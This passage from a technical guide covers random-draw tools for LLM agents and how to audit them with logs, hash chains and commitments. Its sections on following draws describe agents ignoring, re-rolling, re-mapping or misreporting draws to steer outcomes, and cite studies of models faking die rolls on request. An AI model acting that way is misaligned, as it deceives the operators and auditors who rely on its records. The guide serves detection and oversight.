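Returns a random number from 0.000000 to 0.999999.
Call this tool once for every pricing decision, before
you choose a price, even if one price looks better.
First write down the probability of each price and
the range of numbers that selects it. Then call.
Do not use this tool for refunds or delivery dates.
```

The words "even if one price looks better" cover the situation in which Gemma 4 stopped drawing. No experiment has tested such an instruction in a game like Foster's. Anthropic claims, without giving figures, that Claude Fable 5.1 reliably follows explicit instructions to use a tool. It also warns that Fable 5.1 calls search tools less often at the lowest effort setting, which limits how much work the model puts into a reply. The same could happen with a random-number tool, so a builder should count the draws at the setting the live agent will use.

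The host can back up the instruction by refusing any action that has no recorded draw for its `decision_id`. The model would then have to go back and draw. It would already have proposed an action, though, which may make it more likely to override the draw. This arrangement is also untested.

### Forcing the call

Normally the model decides whether to call a tool, but many model providers let the host force a call. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the setting for this `tool_choice`. Google Cloud offers a mode in which the model can produce only function calls, and the developer can limit these to certain functions.

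The options differ in what they guarantee. According to *Feature request*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, forcing one named function makes it the only call in that turn, while `"required"` guarantees a call but not which one. On Anthropic's interface, the model can still call other tools when one is forced. In *Tool choice*, Albert (2024) forced Claude Haiku 5.5 to call a tool that scores a message's sentiment, and the model also called a calculator in the same turn. An extra setting limits the model to a single call.

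Several recent models do not accept forced calls. In late 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos among the models that return an error. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 accept forced calls, but they then skip their reasoning and begin the reply with the call. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that a model made to start with the call would reason inside the call's arguments, which makes the arguments worse.

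The effect of forcing a call depends on the tool. The weighted-choice tool takes the odds as arguments, so a forced call would make the model write them down without having reasoned about them. The model would then make the draw, but the odds could be wrong. The number tool needs no odds, so the model can work them out on its next turn, but the number is already in its context by then. A draw supplied in the prompt has the same weakness. Forcing is safest when the odds are already in the prompt. The host should force only the first turn, since a model that must call the tool on every turn can never give its answer.

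None of these sources tested forced calls with a random-number tool. Forcing the call would have guaranteed that Gemma 4 drew, but it would not have corrected Nemotron's odds, because Nemotron was already drawing.

### Leaving the draw to the host

The host can also make the draw itself, so that the agent never has to decide whether to call the tool. The agent may still not follow the result it is shown, since some of Yang's models ignored their picks. The host can prevent this by also carrying out the drawn action, as in the host-executed design described earlier.

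That design would suit Foster's game because the host can easily play either of two actions, but Foster did not test it. If the model supplied the odds, they could still be wrong, as Nemotron's apparently were.

When a decision recurs with known odds, the builder should therefore fix the odds in code and let the host draw and act. If the agent has to carry out the action itself, the next best choice is to state the odds and explicitly instruct it to call the tool. If the agent also has to find the odds, the builder should test it on lopsided payoffs, with each action listed first in half the runs, and record both the number of draws and the choices. Testing only the symmetric game would have missed the problem, because at $k=2$ all six of Foster's models drew in at least 96 percent of decisions.

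## Checking that the agent follows the number it drew

An agent can call the tool every time and still not do what the number prescribes. Suppose, as in the first example, that the rule is "A if the draw is below 0.25" and the host returns 0.6183, which means B. An agent that leans towards A can still end up there in four ways:

| Departure | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the draw | The agent writes that 0.6183 means B, then chooses A. |
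| Re-rolling | It asks for another number, gets 0.1147 and chooses A. |
| Choosing the mapping after the draw | It decides that A covers the numbers from 0.50 to 0.75, and chooses A. |
| Misreporting the value | It writes that the tool returned 0.1683, and chooses A. |

Any of these can happen by mistake. A model may miscopy a digit, or request a second number because it has lost track of the first. But after a re-roll or a late choice of mapping, the last number matches the action, so someone who reads only the end of the transcript will find nothing wrong.

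### When nothing is at stake

In Foster's task with stated odds, the prompt gave one named letter a probability $\pi$. He checked each action against two rules. The usual rule is "choose the named letter if the draw is below $\pi$". The mirrored rule is "choose the named letter if the draw is at least $1-\pi$", which gives the letter the same probability but uses the upper end of the interval.

| Model | Decisions with a draw | Fit the usual rule | Fit only the mirror image | Fit neither |
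|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,080 | 1,076 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,080 | 1,075 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,080 | 1,066 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4,320 | 4,088 | 232 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4,306 | 4,232 | 66 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 4,300 | 4,229 | 71 | 0 |

Only 8 of about 16,000 decisions fit neither rule, but the last column can only catch departures toward the less likely letter. When $\pi = 0.25$, the more likely letter fits the usual rule if the draw is 0.25 or more and the mirror image if the draw is below 0.75, so it fits at least one of them whatever the draw. An agent that ignored all its draws and always wrote the more likely letter would therefore have no decisions in the last column. A quarter of its decisions would be in the mirror-image column instead.

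Any hidden overrides would therefore be in the mirror-image column. For Gemma 4, 201 of the 232 decisions in that column come from prompts with even odds. The other 31 come from the 3,840 decisions at unequal odds, so even if all 31 were overrides, Gemma 4 would have departed from the usual rule in less than 1 percent of those decisions. Gemma 4 also does not seem to lean towards the more likely letter overall. At unequal odds, it chose the less likely letter 663 times, compared with an average of 666 if it followed the odds exactly.

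The check does not work at even odds, because every answer fits either the usual rule or its mirror image. If $\pi = 1/2$ and the draw is 0.30, for example, the usual rule gives the named letter and the mirror image gives the other one. Of Gemma 4's 480 decisions at even odds, 279 fit the usual rule and 201 fit the mirror image. This split may be harmless, since there is little reason to reserve the lower half of the interval for one of two equally likely letters. But in some of these decisions, Gemma 4 could have read the number first and then picked the mapping that gave the letter it preferred. Ruling this out requires a mapping fixed before the draw, either stated in the prompt or written down by the agent before it calls the tool.

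Re-rolls were rare. In Foster's two tasks, 47 decisions used more than one draw, 30 by Qwen3.8 and 17 by Nemotron. In one Nemotron run that gave no valid answer, the model requested six numbers and the host refused the last two. Foster classified decisions with several draws by the first draw, so some of the eight Qwen3.8 decisions that fit neither rule may be cases in which the model drew again and followed the second number.

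He did not classify his matching-pennies results this way, because the prompt stated no odds to compare the actions with. Haiku's frequencies were close to equilibrium, which could mean that it always followed the number it drew or that its overrides in both directions cancelled out.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether models follow a draw supplied in the prompt. In some versions of their review task, the target was to review 1 or 0.5 percent of requests, and each request had an extra field called `random_draw` that the prompt did not explain. A draw below the target called for a review. Hardly any random draws would have been that low, so the experimenters chose half of the draws to lie below the target. The four models followed the draw in 383 of 384 answers, even when the request's identifier was one that GPT-6 Sol would otherwise have picked for review. The result was the same when the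 field was renamed `nonce`, a programmers' word for a value meant to be used once.

Each model then answered 1,008 new requests with ordinary uniform draws and a 1 percent target, and followed the draw in 1,004 to 1,008 of them. All five exceptions were extra reviews. Claude Sonnet 5 sent one request to review on a draw of 0.0114, close enough to the threshold that rounding might explain it. Gemini 3.8 Flash sent four, all with draws above 0.99. This looks like the mirror-image rule again, except that Gemini also reviewed every request with a draw below 0.01. An agent that always treated both ends of the interval as "review" would review twice the target number of requests.

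When the target is 1 percent, agreement above 99 percent is weak evidence that a model follows its draws, because an agent that never reviewed anything would also agree with about 99 percent of them. The draws that called for a review are a better test, but there were only six. All four models reviewed all six, but a model that followed only 61 percent of such draws would still do so about one time in twenty. The earlier test is better evidence on this point because half of its draws were below the target.

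In the group task, some prompts gave every agent its own random number. In all 768 answers to these prompts, the three models tested participated exactly when that number was below the target of 1/3.

None of this gave the models much reason to depart from the draw. Foster's letters carried no prizes, and the customer requests were invented. In the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the models also could not re-roll, because the number was already in the prompt, or misreport the value, because they had to answer with one of two fixed options.

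### How far a departure shifts the odds

Let $p$ be the probability of the action that the agent leans towards, and let $r$ be the share of unwanted results on which it departs from the draw. If it ignores those results and takes its preferred action, it takes that action with probability

$$p + r(1-p).$$

If it re-rolls once instead and accepts the second number, the probability is

$$p + r(1-p)\,p,$$

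which is a smaller shift, because the second number often brings the same unwanted result. If it keeps drawing until it gets what it wants, up to $n$ draws, the probability is $1-(1-p)^n$.

The table applies these formulas to an agent that should choose A with probability 0.25.

| Habit | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Always follows the draw | 25.0% |
| Re-rolls once after 10% of unwanted results | 26.9% |
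| Ignores 10% of unwanted results | 32.5% |
| Re-rolls once after every unwanted result | 43.8% |
| Picks the usual rule or its mirror image, whichever gives A | 50.0% |
| Re-rolls until A appears, up to four draws | 68.4% |
| Ignores or misreports every unwanted result | 100.0% |

A limit of four draws, like the one in Foster's prompt, therefore still allows a large bias. A tool that returns the same draw however often the agent asks prevents re-rolling, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing which numbers map to which action. If the odds are even and the agent can reverse the usual rule after seeing the number, it can get its preferred action every time.

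Small departures are hard to detect by counting actions. The gap between 26.9 and 25 percent reaches two standard errors only after about 2,100 decisions. If the host has recorded every draw, a checker who compares each draw with the action that followed can find the first re-roll as soon as it happens.

Re-rolls distort the results most when the agent uses them to avoid a rare action. Suppose an agent should review a request whenever it draws a number below 0.01, or 1 percent of the time, but draws again whenever that happens. It then reviews a request only if both numbers are below 0.01, which happens on average once in 10,000 requests instead of once in 100. Someone who counted the reviews would notice eventually, but even an agent that never re-rolls has about a one in twenty chance of reviewing none of 300 requests.

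### Does the agent have a reason to obey?

In the equilibrium of a game that calls for randomizing, a player earns the same on average from each action in its mix. If the draw in Foster's game selects Bottom and Row plays Top anyway, Row neither loses nor gains on average. Following the draw is therefore not a mistake, but any slight preference for another action in the mix is enough to make a player ignore it.

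Ignoring some draws does harm only over many decisions, once an opponent notices the pattern. In matching pennies for $1 a round, an agent that ignores a tenth of its Tails draws plays Heads 55 percent of the time and loses an average of 10 cents a round to an opponent who has noticed. If the opponent also has a habit that makes one action better, the agent has a good reason to change its odds, and it should do so before it draws.

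The absent-minded driver faces the same question without an opponent. When he plans his route in the bar, his best strategy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. Should he still follow the draw once he is at a junction and has drawn a number that means "exit"?

Aumann, Hart and Perry answer by comparing his two actions there. He first needs to know how likely it is that he is at the first junction. Over 300 trips he reaches the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times, so 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second:

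$$\tfrac35\cdot 0 + \tfrac25\cdot 4 = 1.6.$$

If he continues now from the second junction, he reaches the motel and gets 1. If he continues from the first, he comes to the second, where he exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3. That is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 4 + \tfrac23\cdot 1 = 2$ on average. Continuing is therefore worth

$$\tfrac35\cdot 2 + \tfrac25\cdot 1 = 1.6.$$

Both actions score 1.6, so he has no reason to go against the draw. (The figure is higher than his expected payoff of 4/3 from the bar because it averages over arrivals at junctions, and the trips that reach the second junction count twice.)

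Piccione and Rubinstein reached their paradox by letting the driver reconsider the whole plan at the junction. Suppose he still believes that he is at the first junction with probability 3/5, but now picks a new probability $x$ of continuing that will apply both here and at any later junction. His expected payoff is

$$\tfrac35\,(4x - 3x^2) + \tfrac25\,(4 - 3x) = 1.6 + 1.2x - 1.8x^2.$$

At $x = 2/3$ this is 1.6, as before, but its maximum is 1.8, at $x = 1/3$. The driver now wants to continue only half as often as he planned, although his goals have not changed and he has learned nothing he did not expect when he was in the bar. If he acted on this at every junction, his average payoff per trip would fall from 4/3 to 1.

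The two analyses differ in what the driver can change. Piccione and Rubinstein let one change of mind alter his behavior at both junctions. Aumann, Hart and Perry object that he decides only at the junction where he is and has to take his decision at the other one as given. Their argument removes his reason to depart from the plan but gives him no reason to stick to it, since obeying the draw and ignoring it both score 1.6.

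The driver is indifferent only if his instructions give the right odds. Suppose they give 1/3 as the probability of continuing. He then reaches the second junction a third as often as the first, so 3/4 of his arrivals are at the first. By Aumann, Hart and Perry's method, exiting is worth 1 and continuing is worth 2.5, so he has a reason to ignore a draw of "exit". If an agent keeps overriding its draws in one direction, someone may therefore have chosen the wrong odds.

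Audits can create a stronger temptation. Suppose a false claim brings the claimant $300 if nobody audits it and costs a $1,200 penalty if someone does. When the agent audits a quarter of all claims, a false claim loses $75 on average:

$$0.75\cdot 300 - 0.25\cdot 1200 = -75.$$

Claimants who know this stay honest. The agent, though, handles one claim at a time. When the draw selects "audit", the claim is almost certainly honest, so the audit will take an hour and find nothing. But if the agent skips half of the audits it draws, the audit rate falls to 12.5 percent and a false claim earns the claimant $112.50 on average. The audits are worthwhile only because, as a policy, they deter false claims, and an agent told to keep costs down may overlook that when it looks at a single claim.

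Like the driver in the bar, builders want the plan that does best over many decisions, and they cannot count on the agent to find its own reasons for following the draw each time.

### When someone gains from a different result

The best-known way to measure misreporting uses dice. A person sees a die roll, reports it and earns more for a higher number. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate this task to language models. The task paid one cent per point reported over ten rolls. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

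People wrote the models' instructions in their own words. When they asked for honest reports, the models overwhelmingly complied. The experimenters also gave four models 55 instructions from people who had said they wanted full cheating, which meant reporting a six for every roll. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. Human agents who received such instructions were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned money for complying, and many reported the rolls honestly.

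So a model that holds the true value in its context will report a false one if its user asks. The experiment with written instructions was not designed to measure whether a model would misreport on its own initiative to reach a goal. It does show that an agent's account of its draws is only as trustworthy as the people who can write to it. A sales agent may misreport its draws if its user wants the lower price every time.

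Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about honesty to the flat prohibition "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each one either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models mostly continued, except when the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. To get this effect, builders would have to append a specific ban to every user message, which is more awkward than putting it in the system prompt. All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

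In another part of the study, people set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" instead of giving explicit instructions, and a simple program, not a language model, adjusted the reports to match. Only about 15 percent chose full accuracy, while 95 percent of the people who reported their own rolls did so honestly. Someone who wouldn't tell an agent to fake a draw may still tell it to maximize revenue. For most builders, how a language model handles its draws under a goal like that is a more realistic question than whether it obeys an open request to cheat.

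*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put nine models in games with several players, told each one that it had publicly announced a certain action, and asked what it would do. The prompt also told the model to maximize its outcome. On average, the models broke the announcement in 57 percent of scenarios. GPT-5 broke it in 64 percent and Qwen3-30B, the most faithful, in 29 percent. The task involved no random draw, and an announcement made to other players is not an instruction from the person in charge, so the rates are little evidence of how often a model would override a draw. But they give reason to doubt that a model will carry out an action merely because it has been told that the matter is settled.

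Role-playing games come closer, because a model that acts as game master both rolls the dice and tells the story that depends on them. The usual worry is that it will alter a roll to please the player. A TechRadar journalist who won every roll in a game run by Gemini asked whether it had altered the rolls in his favor, and Gemini answered that it used a pseudorandom number generator. The winning streak is weak evidence, and so is the answer, because a model can describe a generator it never called.

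*Setting the DC* presents a Dungeons & Dragons combat simulator as a test for language model agents. According to ScienceBlog, the game master has to call functions that check the line of sight, roll the attack and update the player's health, rather than just narrate that a goblin hits a player. This division of work, which the host-executed design also uses, prevents the model from inventing a roll, but it doesn't measure how often models would alter one if they could.

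A game master can also avoid an unwelcome roll by ruling that no roll is needed. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) sets up a test in which a model reads a player's statement and decides whether the action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. The test presents the same intended action in different rhetorical styles, and the model fails if persuasive wording changes a ruling that should depend only on the rules. The test would be easy to adapt for a claims agent, with a claimant arguing at length that a random check is unnecessary in this case.

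None of these experiments tested whether a model would re-roll an unfavorable draw when the odds were fixed and it could gain from another draw. Foster's game came closest, since its prompt showed prizes and allowed four draws, and four of his six models never took a second. But nobody received the prizes, and the models set their own odds. A model could therefore favor Top without re-rolling, either by skipping the tool or by giving Top a high probability. The experiments also don't show how often a model would refuse to carry out the drawn action, for example because it seemed unfair to a customer.

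### Testing an agent before it goes live

A builder can fill much of this gap for one agent by replacing the random-number tool with a test version that returns preset values. The prompt should keep anything that might lead the live agent to depart from the draw, such as revenue targets, workloads or pleas from customers. It should also state the odds and the mapping, for the reason Foster's even-odds prompts showed.

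Half of the prepared values should select the action that the agent is likely to avoid, as in the first review test by Ezaki and colleagues. If that action has a target probability of 1 percent, the builder would need about 10,000 decisions with ordinary draws to see it selected 100 times, but only 200 with prepared values. The prepared values should look like ordinary draws, such as 0.0037. A second call for the same decision should return a value that selects the other action, so that the agent has a real opportunity to re-roll, even if the live tool will not offer one.

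The builder should count how often the agent departs from the draw after welcome results and, separately, after unwelcome ones. If the rates are similar, the agent probably has trouble with the arithmetic, and a weighted-choice tool would help. If nearly all the departures follow unwelcome results, the agent is steering the outcome, and better arithmetic will not stop it. Swapping the two actions' labels in half of the runs shows whether the agent is avoiding the action itself or only its label.

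Even if an agent follows all 100 unwelcome draws in a test, the true rate at which it ignores such draws could still be as high as 3 percent. If the agent favors an action with a target of 25 percent, ignoring 3 percent of the draws that select something else would raise that action's share to about 27 percent. That may be acceptable for a discount but not for a security patrol, where the host, not the agent, should carry out the drawn action.

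## Logging draws so that others can check them

After tests with prepared draws end and the agent goes live, a builder, customer or regulator may want to check a real decision, often weeks later. An ordinary transcript is a poor record for this because it may contain the draw but not the odds or the mapping, and the model's own account of what it drew can be false.

### The record for one decision

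The host should write a separate two-part record for each decision. It writes the first part before the draw and never changes it afterwards. In one invented example, an agent should audit an insurance claim with probability 0.25.

```
before the draw
  decision_id   claim-4471-audit
  options       audit, skip
  weights       1, 3 (total 4)
  mapping       audit if draw < 0.250000, otherwise skip
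  source        draw service v2, key no. 81
after the draw
  draw 1        0.118204, selects audit
  draw 2        0.731990, selects skip
  executed      skip
  reason        "The first draw looked like an error."
```

The agent's first draw, 0.118204, selected an audit, so the agent asked for another number and acted on that one. A tool that allows one draw per decision would have returned 0.118204 again, but the host should still log the second request, because it shows that the agent tried to replace its first draw.

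| Field | What a checker can find with it |
|---|---|
| Decision identifier | Two records for one claim, which means a re-roll under a new name |
| Options | An action missing from the list |
| Weights | Odds that differ from the policy |
| Mapping | A mapping chosen to suit the draw |
| Source | A test generator left switched on, or a key shared by mistake |
| Numbered draws | A re-roll, a missing draw or a misreported value |
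| Executed action | An override |
| Reason | Whether the agent describes an override as a mistake, a refusal or a preference |

The mapping matters most when the odds are even, as in Foster's task, because no one can then tell from the draws alone whether the agent picked its mapping after seeing the number.

The "executed" field should come from the software that carried out the action, not from the model's message. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes an agent log in which each entry has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the change it caused. Five more fields cover automatic rule checks, human approvals, the material the agent used, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. None of the eight fields is meant for odds or a mapping, so a builder who adopts this format should log the odds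 and mapping as a separate event before the draw.

Their format deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and versions, and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An agent that works out its own odds must therefore put them in a tool call or a visible message for them to be logged.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a particular rule check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just that one.

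### How long it takes to catch a re-roll

A checker without a draw log can only count actions. Suppose an agent should choose A 25 percent of the time, but re-rolls once after 10 percent of the unwanted results. By the formula in the last section, this raises the share of A to 26.9 percent, a shift $\delta$ of about 1.9 points. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, the checker needs about

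$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = 7.84\cdot\frac{0.1875}{0.01875^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

decisions.

With a complete log, the checker only has to find one decision with two draws to detect re-rolling. Unwanted results make up 75 percent of first draws, and the agent re-rolls 10 percent of them, so 7.5 percent of decisions contain a re-roll. The chance that $n$ decisions contain no re-rolls is $0.925^n$, which falls below 5 percent at $n = 39$.

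| Habit, with a target of 25% | Share of A | Decisions needed by counting (80% chance) | Decisions needed with a log (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rolls once after 10% of unwanted results | 26.9% | 4,200 | 39 |
| Ignores 10% of unwanted results | 32.5% | 260 | 39 |
| Ignores 10% of B results and 30% of A results | 25.0% | no number is enough | 19 |

In the last row, the overrides in the two directions cancel out. If A means "audit", this agent could spare the claimants it favors and audit others instead, and its audit rate would still be exactly right.

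Estimating how often re-rolls happen takes more records than finding one. If 39 decisions contain three re-rolls, the true rate could be between about 2 and 21 percent. Counting how often each number is drawn can also help reveal a faulty generator, because each record will look fine on its own if the agent followed the number correctly.

### Recomputing the draws

Foster's archive lets a checker recalculate every number, whereas a list of draws only shows what the host wrote down. For each draw, his host calculated a new seed from a master seed for the model, the decision identifier and the draw's number within that decision (1 for the first, 2 for the second). The models never saw the seeds. The archive also holds the settings, the exact prompts, copies of the source code and the original responses from the model providers.

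His audit program then checked three things:

1. Each recorded draw matches the value recomputed from its seed.
2. Each processed reply matches the provider's original response.
3. Each recorded action is the one in the model's final reply, not in an earlier message.

Including the ordinal number makes a re-roll hard to hide. Suppose someone deletes draw 1 from the record above and renumbers draw 2 as draw 1. A checker who recomputes draw 1 will get 0.118204 instead of the recorded 0.731990. The method also lets the checker verify any decision separately. If one generator supplied all the decisions in sequence, the checker would have to replay it from the start, and one missing draw would leave every later value mismatched with the record.

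A live system needs a better secret than Foster's experiment did. His master seeds were numbers such as 2026101701, which looks like a date followed by a counter and which an opponent could guess. A live host can use the keyed hash introduced earlier, with a random 256-bit key and the decision identifier and ordinal number as the text. A checker who receives the key later can recompute the draws. If the host used Python's `secrets` module instead, nobody could recompute the draws, and the checker would have to trust the log.

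The operator, the company that runs the host, can still cheat with a keyed hash. If it knows the key, it can compute the draws for many identifiers in advance and choose one that gives the result it wants. At odds of 1/4, about one identifier in four selects an audit. The identifier should therefore be something the operator cannot freely choose, such as a claim number issued when the customer files the claim. The operator could also try many keys and keep a convenient one, unless it has to commit to a key beforehand, as the next section explains.

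### Auditing token sampling

If the agent chooses without a tool, an auditor could in principle replay the token sampling. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the replay produces the same text as the original run if it uses the same weights, tokenizer, context, sampling code and generator state, and computes exactly the same scores. Both runs then have the same probabilities and pseudorandom number, so they pick the same token. Their contexts still match after that, so the next token matches too, but a single different token can change everything that follows.

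Getting exactly the same scores is the hardest condition to meet. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the calculations. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores from one run to the next, even with the same seed.

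Small differences in numerical precision can change which tokens are picked when a long reply is replayed. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared models running at the usual 16-bit precision with a 32-bit reference. For Qwen3-32B, the two sets of token probabilities were more than 0.1 apart in total variation distance at 0.17 percent of steps. At that rate, a reply of 10,000 tokens would contain about 17 such steps. At each one, a replay at the higher precision would have more than a one in ten chance of picking a different token, even with the same random number.

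Guo and colleagues designed an audit that does not need an exact replay:

1. The provider publishes a hash that fixes which model it claims to run.
2. With each reply, it records the scores behind every token and gives the customer a hash that fixes them.
3. An auditor poses as a customer, sends ordinary requests and asks for proof once the replies have arrived.
4. The provider runs the reference model again, forces it to follow the tokens of the original reply, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the reference scores.

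Rounding produces small distances, while a cheaper model or lower precision produces larger ones. Recording the scores reduced the number of requests a server could handle by 1 percent or less. Proving one reply took 400 to 900 times as long as writing it, so the auditor can check only a small sample of replies.

If the provider cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and each audit of such a request catches it with probability $d$, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of missing it down to $\eta$ is

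$$N = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this gives about 3,000 decisions. The same formula gives the 39 decisions above when $\alpha = 0.075$ and $d = 1$. We set $d = 1$ there because a complete log reveals every re-roll in the decisions it covers.

This kind of audit is a poor fit for random decisions. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, because it has to cheat often to save much money. But a single rigged decision can be valuable, and a small sample would probably miss it. They consider providers that substitute a cheaper model, lower the precision or inflate bills, but not providers that pick their random numbers to get a certain answer.

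Even a perfect replay would not show that the agent used the right odds. If a model reaches "skip" in its reasoning and then writes that word with near certainty, the transcript doesn't show how often the same prompt would have led to "audit". If the agent uses a tool for the draw, the record contains the odds, and the auditor has to check only one number.

### Protecting the log from later changes

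The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe any cryptographic protection against tampering. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and finding a different text with the same hash is infeasible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes a draw in entry 50, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 51.

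Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every entry from 51 onward. This fails if another party already holds one of the later hashes. Operators can therefore *anchor* the log by regularly placing a recent hash somewhere they cannot alter it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor one hash for a whole batch of entries, such as 100. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a *Merkle tree*. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the operator needs to show only seven other hashes instead of the other 99 entries. If $M_t$ is the final hash of batch $t$, the software publishes

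$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}),$$

where $\|$ means that the two values are joined together. Each published value depends on the one before it, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The values go to a blockchain, a public database that no single party controls.

They tested the system by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows how often the checking program noticed.

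| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry held a copy of its hash. The bottom row is especially relevant to random draws, because an operator could keep one log in which a claim drew "audit" and another in which it drew "skip", then produce whichever is convenient. Each log would be consistent by itself, so only an anchored hash shows which one came first. These results also depend on what evidence survives, since entries that an intruder cuts from the end of the log are lost unless a copy exists elsewhere.

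The protection adds little time or storage per entry. A typical protected entry took 48 microseconds to write and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At projected fees, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, that batch size leaves up to 100 seconds of recent entries without an anchor. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

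Many builders do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may also find it cheaper to use that than a blockchain. In the simplest case, an operator could email the latest hash to its auditor every hour. A public blockchain is worth considering when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The experiments did not include the alternatives, so this advice rests on a comparison of their designs.

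### Gaps in the log

A log contains only the events sent to it. An agent that can run Python could generate its own numbers in the sandbox and never call the tool. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, their checks can detect a missing batch but not an event that the software never recorded. The host can reduce this risk by refusing any action without a recorded draw. An auditor can also compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of claims the finance department paid.

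Abandoned sessions are easier to overlook. If an agent draws "audit", then crashes or writes an unusable reply, and the host starts again with a fresh draw, the effect is the same as a re-roll, even if nobody intended it. In Foster's experiments with the tool, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron each needed about 13,280 runs to produce 12,960 valid decisions. He discarded and replaced the other 2.4 percent. Most had hit the length limit or broken the answer format, but in four, Nemotron declined to choose.

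The effect of losing failed sessions depends on the odds. If an agent should choose A 25 percent of the time and 2.4 percent of its sessions fail, all of them after draws other than A, the share of A among the rest rises only to 25.6 percent. But if it should audit 1 percent of claims, the same failure rate could remove every audit. Foster kept every draw, including those from discarded runs, so others can check whether failures were more common after certain draws. In a live system, a restarted session should receive the draw already stored for that decision, and the checker should look for records that have a draw but no action.

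The log gives the least protection against the party that writes it. An operator who wants to skip an audit can skip it first and then enter a draw that selects "skip". A hash chain would protect this false entry as well as a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues state the same limit for intruders, writing that nobody can trust entries made after an intruder has taken over the host.

Anchoring does not prove the order of events within a batch either. The host may write the odds and the draw only a second apart, so both usually end up in the same batch. The anchored hash shows that both existed when the batch was anchored, but the operator could have written the odds after seeing the draw. To convince an outsider, the operator would have to anchor the odds before making the draw.

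### What to keep secret, and until when

Some of the record would help an opponent who saw it too early. The key is the most sensitive item, because anyone who has it can compute every draw that depends on it, including future ones. The "source" field should therefore contain only the key's number. The host can change keys every day or week and release an old key once all the decisions that used it are over.

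The draw and the action it selects must stay hidden until nobody can exploit them. In matching pennies, that is when both players have shown their coins, and on a security patrol, it is when the inspection is finished. A claimant who learned early about an audit might withdraw the claim, so that draw should stay secret until the audit is complete.

Publishing a hash of the draw does not keep the draw secret. A draw with six decimals has only a million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The host can prevent this by adding a long random value to the entry before hashing it.

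The odds and the mapping can often be public. An opponent gains nothing from knowing that the agent shows Heads half the time, and audits deter false claims only if claimants have some idea of the audit rate. But if the odds are wrong, publishing them lets an opponent exploit them without having to estimate them first.

Records may also contain personal details about customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three decisions out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. However, all the keys in a batch come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch.

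The agent does not need to see the log of its past choices either. In Foster's history test, which offered no tool, the two models that filled quotas almost never chose the less likely letter in the first of ten decisions but did choose it later. Nobody has tested whether an agent with a tool would also override a draw to fill a quota, for example by refusing a third audit in a row. A builder can avoid this risk by keeping the log out of the agent's context.

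## Committing to a draw before revealing it

Even with a tamper-proof log, an operator that wants to skip the audit of claim 4471 could keep trying keys until one gives a draw above 0.25. A safeguard against this has to be in place before the draw is made.

Four parties could spoil a draw or profit from it:

- *The operator* picks a number that suits it, as with claim 4471.
- *The agent* sees the number first and then fits its odds or its mapping to it.
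- *An outsider* predicts the draw, for example a claimant who wants to know which claims will escape an audit.
- *A tool server run by another company* returns chosen values. It could send honest numbers for most decisions and rig only the valuable ones, which a test of frequencies would probably miss.

### Hiding and binding

The basic protection is a *commitment*, a published value that fixes a secret without showing it. It must be *hiding*, meaning that people who see it cannot work out the secret, and *binding*, meaning that its publisher cannot later pass off a different secret as the original.

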